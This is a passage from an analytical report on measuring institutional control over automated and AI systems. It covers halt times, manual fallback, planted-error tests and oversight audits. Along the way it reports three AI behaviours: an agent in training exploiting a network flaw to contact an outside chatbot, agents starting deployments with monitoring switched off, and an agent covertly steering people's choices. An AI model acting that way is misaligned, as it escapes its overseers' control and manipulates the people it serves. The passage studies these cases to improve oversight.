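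Some of the harm is permanent. The Federal Court refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers bereaved relatives who became mentally ill as a result.

The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. But the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts, so it will pay out around A$1.4 billion. Roughly half of that is money it had taken from people unlawfully. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the wider package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the largest part.

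The first settlement also shows that a lack of objections can be weak evidence that a settlement is fair. Only 680 of about 648,000 people in the class action objected, around 0.1%, and the judge counted this among the reasons for approving it. But people had never seen documents that could have given them grounds to object. Five years later, the same court replaced the settlement with an agreement that added almost five times as much money.

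### How many mistakes before the halt

Correcting decisions one by one is slow, so it matters how many wrong ones a process makes before people stop it. The number is

wrong decisions = decisions per hour × error rate × hours to detect and stop

A credit officer who decides 25 loan applications an hour and gets 5% wrong makes 50 mistakes in a 40-hour week. A model with the same error rate that decides 5,000 an hour makes 250 mistakes every hour. To limit the damage to 50 mistakes, the bank would have to notice the fault and stop the model within 12 minutes.

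When an automated system goes wrong, switching it off often takes less time than noticing the fault or deciding to act. For example, a bank's staff might take eight hours to notice a fault in a model, two hours to agree to switch it off, and ten minutes to do so.

| Stage | Time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 8 hours | 2,000 |
| Deciding to stop | 2 hours | 500 |
| Stopping the model | 10 minutes | 42 |

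Noticing the fault in half the time would prevent 1,000 mistakes, while a faster off switch could prevent at most 42. Knight Capital's faulty trading went on for 45 minutes partly because its engineers could not find the cause.

Small faults can do more damage than large ones because they take longer to notice. If the model suddenly gets half its decisions wrong, staff may spot the problem in six minutes, after 250 mistakes. If it gets an extra 0.5% wrong and nobody notices for 30 days, it makes 18,000 extra mistakes. A bank should therefore test its alarms with small faults as well as large ones.

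The longest delay in stopping Robodebt was in deciding to stop it. The Federal Court considered that the scheme's lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, yet it ran for another two and a half years. It affected about 8,000 people a month on average. At that rate, stopping it in 2017 would have spared around 240,000 people, though the real number depends on how the debts were spread over time.

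When an institution wants to change a process instead of stopping it, the time this takes runs from the order until every decision follows the new rule. In March 2020, the US Congress gave unemployed people a flat extra US$600 a week instead of a percentage of their former wages, partly because many states' old computer systems could not have handled the more complicated calculation in time. Congress still had full authority to choose another policy, but the time needed to change the software limited its options.

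An institution can measure how long it takes to change an automated process by recording when it orders each change and running test cases until the new rule works everywhere. A programmer's report that the new code is ready is not enough, because one server may still be running the old code, as happened at Knight Capital.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

AI companies have begun to publish how fast they can stop their own systems. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

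Control Room cuts off the model instead of relying on the researchers' programs to stop themselves. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if someone has ordered the job to stop. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until service resumes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). This is a good design because an agent could not keep running by disabling the system meant to stop it.

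However, the 35-second figure leaves out most of what determines the damage, including the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a separate description of the system, says the clock starts at "a decision to intervene".

An incident two months earlier shows how long those stages can take. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The process took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, nearly 300 times as long as 35 seconds.

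These timings don't show how long staff spent deciding whether to stop the job and how long they spent stopping it. Control Room would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours if staff spent most of that time trying to shut the job down, but almost none if they spent it working out whether the problem was serious. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web (2026) had reported that OpenAI's responders pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Either that rule did not apply to this job, the responders did not follow it, or they at first thought the alert was harmless.

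Even 35 seconds can matter when many agents work at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and about ten million in 2 hours and 48 minutes.

The figure also covers only research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for shutting down the services it offers customers, according to 凤凰网. Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. Someone still has to find and stop any programs it started, and nobody can take back a message that someone has read.

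A fast halt also doesn't help if managers are reluctant to order one. OpenAI showed some willingness when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents, but it was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web. Even with that authority, the government would need to learn of an incident in time to act.

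Unannounced drills would provide a better indicator. OpenAI could have an agent in a sealed environment do something forbidden but harmless, and measure the time from that action until the job stopped. If it published the time for each stage, readers could see whether the weak point was the software, the staff or the rules they follow.

### Going back to human operation

An institution can safely stop an automated system only if it can manage without it. A bank can usually pause lending for a day, but a hospital cannot pause treatment, and a welfare office that switches off its payment system stops paying benefits. Manual fallback is an institution's ability to keep essential services running without the automated system.

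Suppose a bank's model decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and only ten of the bank's officers can still assess loans unaided. If each can properly assess 20 a day, they could handle 200 applications a day without the model, and the backlog would grow by 1,800 a day. This may be tolerable in a short outage, because the repaired model could clear the backlog in an afternoon. If the bank no longer trusts the model and wants to stop using it permanently, it would need 90 more qualified officers.

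The cost of leaving the system would include those officers' pay, the fee for ending the contract, the expense of moving the records, and the business lost in the meantime. If a recruit takes five years to qualify, the bank cannot shorten the wait much by spending more. The bank should calculate this cost every year, because a growing cost means that its managers are losing the option to leave, whether or not they want to use it.

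To pass the reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend, an organisation would need to preserve institutional knowledge as well as individual skill. Few organisations test themselves voluntarily, since it costs money and annoys customers, but accidents and attacks sometimes force staff to work without their usual computers. The outages below show what happens then, although none of the systems involved was an AI system making decisions.

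### Ireland's health service in 2021

In March 2021, an employee of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, opened an infected spreadsheet. Criminals then spent eight weeks moving through the network. On 13 May, a security supplier emailed the HSE a warning about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems. The next day, the criminals encrypted many of the HSE's systems and demanded a ransom, and the HSE switched off all its IT to contain the damage.

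Hospitals went back to pen and paper. Emergency departments stayed open and the COVID-19 vaccination programme continued, but in some areas appointments fell by about 80%. The Rotunda, a large maternity hospital in Dublin, cancelled most outpatient visits except those for women at least 36 weeks pregnant. Radiotherapy was badly disrupted, and some cancer patients had to go to private hospitals.

The HSE's recovery time depended partly on the criminals, who released a decryption key after six days although the HSE did not pay the ransom. Even with the key, recovery took more than four months. By 21 September, the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC, the consultancy that reviewed the attack, concluded that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

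Doctors and nurses still had their medical skills, but they lacked test results, scans and patients' histories, and some could not use email or phones to ask for them. A test of whether staff can do the work unaided would have missed this problem. Likewise, a bank officer who can assess a loan from the papers still needs access to them.

The attack was a harsher test than losing an AI system would be, in that the bank's officers would normally still have their records and telephones if its loan model failed. But it was also an easier test, because many hospital staff had worked with paper before and returned to methods they knew. Staff who have only ever approved a model's decisions would have no earlier method to use.

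### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Ireland's outage affected one organisation, but an outage caused by CrowdStrike, an American security company, affected thousands at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. A crashed computer often could not download the correction, so a technician had to restart it in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. It took until 25 July for about 97% of the affected systems to come back online.

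CrowdStrike's time to halt was 78 minutes, and the time to undo the damage was about six days. A company that reported only the first figure would badly mislead customers about how much harm a fault could do them.

Many services kept running, but more slowly. In England, the outage took down the appointment and records system that about 60% of family doctors used. Those doctors used paper notes to see patients and wrote prescriptions by hand. The emergency phone line kept working. The system began to come back the next day, but delays continued into the following week. In India, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand.

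Airlines worldwide cancelled about 5,000 flights on the first day, just under 5% of those scheduled. The same faulty update hit several airlines, so the differences between them are more informative than the total. American Airlines was close to normal by the next day, while Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Delta had aircraft and pilots, but its crew-tracking software could not process so many changes at once, and staff struggled to work out by hand where crew members were and who could legally fly. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while Microsoft, the maker of Windows, suggested that Delta's own technology was out of date. Whoever was right, people could do each job without the software but could not coordinate thousands of them. An institution could easily miss this problem if it tests its manual fallback on only a few cases.

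Such outages are imperfect experiments because they happen at random times, they usually end within days, and staff can postpone work because they expect the computers to return. A hospital's performance during a week on paper is weak evidence of how it would cope with a year. Institutions also rarely publish how much work they handled during an outage, possibly because the systems that normally count it are down. After every outage, they could at least report how much work they did each day as a percentage of normal, how long they took to clear the backlog, and which tasks nobody could do by hand.

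### Impact tolerances

Since March 2022, UK financial regulators have required banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services, such as letting customers make payments. For each service, the firm must set in advance an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption that would be tolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected.

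Firms then list the people, technology and suppliers that each service depends on and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a major supplier. They have to assume the failure happens, so they cannot pass by arguing that their defences would prevent it. Each firm's board must approve a written assessment of the results. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances.

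The rule turns a vague aim into a comparison of two numbers. If a bank sets a tolerance of two days for business loans and needs five days to start deciding them without its model, it has a gap of three days to close. Supervisors can also compare banks that offer the same service. But firms choose their own tolerances, so a bank could close the gap by raising its tolerance to five days. Banks may also test by discussing a switch-off instead of carrying one out, and staff will tend to be more optimistic in a discussion.

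The main weakness of impact tolerances as an indicator of practical control is that they measure whether a service continues, not whether people could run it. A bank could meet its tolerance by switching to a backup copy of the same loan model. Customers would get their decisions on time even if no one at the bank could assess a loan. If a fault in the model caused the disruption, the backup would have the same fault.

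Regulators could add a separate test for services that depend heavily on automated decisions. On one day a year, a bank, for example, would have people decide a random tenth of its applications without any model, and report how many they completed and how many they got wrong. If they finished only half, the bank would know that its current staff could handle at most a twentieth of its normal volume.

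## What the indicators can and cannot show when read together

If a regulator averages its figures for the abilities that practical control requires, good results for some abilities can hide the complete loss of another. Regulators will be tempted to do this anyway, because a single score is easy to rank and to put in a headline.

### Two institutions and an average

The scores below are an illustration. They run from 0 (the ability is gone) to 1 (the ability is fully intact).

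| | Institution A | Institution B |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Checking | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Working without the machine | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Stopping | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0 |

B has the higher mean, although nobody there can stop its automated system. Its staff might spot a fault within minutes and know the right decisions, yet be unable to prevent the system from making the wrong ones. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so one zero makes the result zero.

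The ranking by mean also depends on the weights, and the data don't determine which weights are right. B leads when each ability counts for a quarter of the total, but A leads once stopping counts for more than a third.

The other two summaries, the geometric mean and the minimum, also have faults. If B scored 0.01 for stopping instead of 0, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.29, though B would be hardly any safer. The minimum tends to be too low when scores contain measurement error. A's four true scores are all 0.6, but if each were measured with a typical error of 0.1, the lowest measured score would average about 0.5. All three summaries also assume that 0.6 means the same thing for every ability. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors can simply be scored 0.6, but a halt time of 35 seconds has no obvious score.

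It is better to publish the figures separately and set a minimum for each. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed standard for approving high-risk AI systems, does this, so high accuracy cannot make up for poor control. The minimums can still take into account that some abilities partly replace others. For example, an institution that can easily undo any decision doesn't need to check each one as carefully beforehand.

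### Combinations worth watching

Some indicators say much more in pairs. If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed decisions, and planted errors resemble real ones, then

share of the machine's errors that people catch = (1 − automated share) × catch rate

Suppose the share of decisions a bank's model makes without human review rises from 60% to 90% over two years, while the share of planted errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. The share of the model's errors that people catch would fall from 24% to 3%. The rise in automation alone would have reduced it to 6%, and the fall in the reviewers' catch rate alone would have reduced it to 12%.

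Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, regard a similar combination as a warning sign at AI companies: AI takes over more of the review while people become less able to catch what it misses. They estimate that people at Anthropic read about one in every one to two million transcripts of agents' work on its most-used internal platform. Reading so few could be enough if software picked the right transcripts and the readers were very good at catching problems, but no company has published a test of its human reviewers.

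Other combinations are informative too, though each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Combination | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall but the machine's error rate doesn't | Reviewers are deferring | The remaining errors are harder to spot |
| Results improve but staff's unaided scores fall | The institution depends more on the machine | Many staff are new |
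| Halting stays quick but capacity for manual work shrinks | People can switch the machine off but can't manage without it | Demand for the service has fallen |
| Monitoring software raises more flags and people take longer to resolve them | Reviewers are overwhelmed | Engineers made the software too sensitive |

The last combination can quickly create a large backlog. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, the staff would need about two years to clear the flags, although a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

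Averaging across departments causes the same problem as averaging across abilities. A company might have ten lines of research, each made up of ten equally large tasks, with AI leading 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in each line, so that people still do much of the work in every line. Or the 26 might include every task in two of the lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

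### When delegation and loss look alike

Officers who have good reason to trust an excellent model and officers who have stopped using their own judgment can produce the same automated share, override rate and review time. Planting errors in the model's output can help distinguish the two groups, because it tests whether officers are able to catch mistakes as well as recording what they do.

Tests can show that staff are unable to do a task unaided, but not whether the institution chose to give up the skill. If a bank's loan officers fail a test of unaided lending, the bank may have lost the skill without noticing, or its board may have decided to give up manual lending after seeing what it would cost to keep. The board's papers would help to show which happened, provided that someone wrote down the decision and the directors understood it.

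### Goodhart's law and the extra signature

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI makes this worse because an agent can pursue a measured target much faster than people can check whether what they care about is improving.

Suppose a regulator requires a second officer to sign every large loan. If each officer independently catches 40% of the AI model's errors, together they catch 64%. If the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, they still catch 40%. If the first officer also becomes less careful because a colleague will be checking, they catch fewer than before. The bank can report twice as many signatures in all three cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that such arrangements can create an illusion of control. They can also make overseers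 the scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

One defence is to choose indicators that are hard to fake. Review times, for example, will show when a signature was given instantly. Another is to test under stress. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), a paper on language models in financial decisions, observes that surface compliance accompanies real governance in normal conditions but diverges from it under stress. A bank that plants test errors only in quiet weeks will learn little about how its officers review loans on the last day of the quarter.

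Planted-error tests come closer to measuring control than signatures do, but managers can still choose easy errors or warn their staff, so an outsider should choose the errors and the timing. Pistillo and colleagues give two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Even these tests probably overstate performance, because people take more care when they suspect a test.

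### AI use that nobody records

The credit officer might photograph a loan file, give it to a chatbot on her own phone and type its conclusion into the bank's system, which would record a human decision. If the bank's official automated share is 60%, and officers copy a fifth of the remaining decisions from chatbots without thinking about them, the true share is 68%. If the bank banned chatbots, officers might admit to using them less but use them just as much.

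AI companies have gaps in their records as well. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports monitoring coverage only for its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors its models in most but not all settings. OpenAI's agents have also started deployments with monitoring switched off.

An anonymous survey can roughly estimate secret chatbot use if it protects the people who answer. Each officer tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether she uses a chatbot for her decisions. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin or from chatbot use. About half the officers will say yes because of the coin. If 60% say yes, the extra 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of officers use chatbots for their decisions. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, and with 100 officers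 the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way.

A supervised test without phones avoids part of the problem. It will show whether a loan officer can still assess a loan herself, but not how often she uses a chatbot.

### Compared with what?

People never fully controlled their institutions. The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt without knowing about the legal risk, and no AI was involved. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses two versions of this objection to the idea of losing control. One is that people cannot lose control they never had. The other, from some social theorists, is that an outsider can disturb a complex system but never control it. The paper replies that control can be imperfect and still meaningful. It adds that these theorists recommend observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, which is much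 of what control consists of.

The objection implies that measurements should be compared with what people managed before, not with perfection. Suppose officers catch 40% of the errors planted in a model's recommendations. If the same officers used to catch 50% of the errors in junior colleagues' recommendations, the model accounts for a loss of at most 10 percentage points, rather than 60.

Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option without it. The agent had a large effect if that baseline was 30%, but little effect if it was 80%.

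Baselines are easy to collect before an institution automates but often impossible to collect afterwards. A bank that replaced its junior staff with AI three years ago can no longer test how well its officers checked the juniors' work. Its old files show which recommendations officers changed, but not which errors they missed. The bank could compare itself with one that still employs juniors, but the two will differ in other ways.

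Some comparisons between people and machines stop being useful as AI output grows. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. If the next project produces twice as much text, the ratio of machine output to what a person can read will double, but one person already could not read all the text from the first project.

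### Where to draw the line

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, partly about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. For example, a rule that loan officers must spend five minutes on each file is easy to enforce, but a bank could follow it and still lend exactly as its model recommends. The bank could instead be required to "retain control", which is the real aim, but nobody could enforce that requirement.

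Chance makes any precise threshold look even more arbitrary. Suppose a bank retrains every officer who catches fewer than 10 of 20 planted errors. An officer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 13% chance of failing, while one who catches only 40% has a 24% chance of passing. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

A threshold can be useful even if its exact value is arbitrary, as with a speed limit. Without one, managers can decide each year that the latest figure is tolerable, which is why Bodkin and colleagues gave their comprehension audits a pass mark. Crossing a threshold can also start an investigation instead of shutting a system down, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive.

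Five of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often because they expected any threshold set now to look silly later. That worry is reasonable when the technology changes this fast. However, reporting doesn't oblige anyone to act. The Australian government received repeated warnings about Robodebt and continued the scheme for years.

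### Would people let it happen?

Some critics doubt the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which makes these measurements seem urgent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

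Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. People are therefore unlikely to lose influence uniformly across the world. They might even react to the prospect of very powerful AI so strongly that they change its course before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If he is right, a rise in the automated share from 40% to 60% would not justify predicting that it will reach 80%.

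This is a good argument against confident forecasts but a weaker one against measurement, since people can only resist a change they notice, and there is little to notice while an institution's officers stay in place and still sign its decisions. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt. He does not say under what conditions resistance would win.

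His critique does suggest that analysts should also count the systems that institutions withdraw, the staff they rehire, and the laws and union agreements that limit AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. According to Chin and colleagues, it later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. A chart of AI adoption that ended in 2024 would have shown no sign of this reversal. Publishing an indicator could also prompt people to resist the trend it measures. If a bank's falling catch rate alarmed its customers and the bank retrained its officers, the warning would look mistaken in hindsight.

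Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give a different reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. Regulation, professional norms and inertia slow change, and existing institutions provide stability, though they need serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had already compared AI to electricity and the internet. If change is this slow, most institutions will have time to notice a loss of control and correct it, and lagging indicators may be good enough.

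In 2024, 2% of British financial firms' AI uses were fully autonomous, which is consistent with slow change. But Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. AI companies are probably the least typical institutions, so slow change is still a fair guess for banks and ministries.

Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks, such as unnecessarily slow drug testing. But a useless approval step and one that stops a dangerous drug both appear in the data as waiting time, so an institution should find out how many errors a step catches before removing it.

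Both critiques are about how society as a whole will change. A bank can lose control of its lending even if gradual disempowerment never happens, so neither critique gives it much reason to stop measuring the indicators.

### Controlling the outcome instead of the machine

Chin and colleagues ask what people should try to keep control of. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. A farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry, so power over the crops is not enough. People also may not need to control every part of a process. A shepherd with a dog can get the flock where it needs to go without commanding each sheep. Similarly, people might keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved.

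Control in this sense always belongs to someone at a particular level of the institution, and losing it at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The credit officer may have lost control over individual loans while the bank's directors still control its lending as a whole.

If this is right, measurement should start with an institution's goals. A bank might aim to lend to sound local businesses and keep its losses below 2%. An analyst would check how often the bank meets these goals and whether it can change them. For instance, the directors could decide to lend more to new businesses and see six months later whether lending had shifted as they intended. If it had, the officer's three overrides in 50,000 files would matter less. Changing the goal is important because a model nobody controls might happen to produce the results the directors already wanted.

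Judging control by whether people achieve their goals has at least three limits. It can reveal a problem late, because a bank can meet its goals for years with a model that it could neither repair nor replace. The result also depends on whose goals are measured, since directors may get what they want while applicants lose any way to challenge a refusal. Finally, the approach can fail if AI influences the goals themselves, because directors who ask an AI system what to aim for and then achieve it will score perfectly. Chin and colleagues recognise that AI can distort how people set goals, but to detect this, an analyst would need a record of what the directors wanted before they asked.

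Under their definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, and the automated share doesn't measure that loss. AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but courts still need a lot of time to check it. Human judges could decide every case in a court, giving it an automated share of zero, and still become unable to tell which evidence is real. To detect this problem, the court would need to track how much material arrives, how long it takes to verify and how large the backlog is.

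### Who should measure

Someone has to collect all this, and the people with the best access have the strongest reasons to make the results look good.

| Who measures | Access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| The institution | Its own logs, staff and systems | Wants to look in control, but also to avoid expensive failures |
| Auditors | Whatever the contract or the law gives them | Need a reputation for honesty, but want the client to hire them again |
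| Regulators | Can demand records and order tests if the law allows | Answer to the public, but may lack expertise or fear driving business away |
| Outside researchers | Mostly public data | Free to criticise, but rewarded for striking results |

AI companies publish figures voluntarily, sporadically and each in its own way, as Pistillo and colleagues complain. Outside assessments help only as far as the company allows access. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 was the most extensive so far, but it contained redactions, and a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

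Audit standards often don't require auditors to have access to staff. Bodkin and colleagues describe AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that covers access to AI systems, data and documents. It doesn't require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff who did the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires companies to have management processes for AI. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that a bank has a procedure for overriding its model, but not that anyone there could tell when to use it. Brundage and colleagues propose more demanding audits, in which auditors would have months of access and could interview staff.

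Regulators can compel answers, as the rules for clinical laboratories show. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI, a US centre for AI standards, to define what AI companies must report about delegation to AI, and want independent or government assessors to check the reports. Companies could send sensitive figures to the government in confidence, which would address their concern about competitors, but the public would have to trust assessors whose evidence it couldn't see. Apollo Research tests AI companies' monitoring systems, so it might gain work from such a rule. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare".

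Outside researchers have the least access, but they used public data to find the contradictions in platforms' moderation reports and the decline in code-review comments. They can't plant errors in a bank's loan files or measure how long its emergency shutdown takes.

A planted-error test can combine these strengths. An auditor could write the flawed loan files and choose the test date, the bank could run the files through its normal process, and the regulator could receive the raw results at the same time as the bank's managers. Researchers could later study anonymised results from many banks. At least one person at the bank would have to know which files were fake, so that no money was lent on them, and that person should not be the reviewers' manager.
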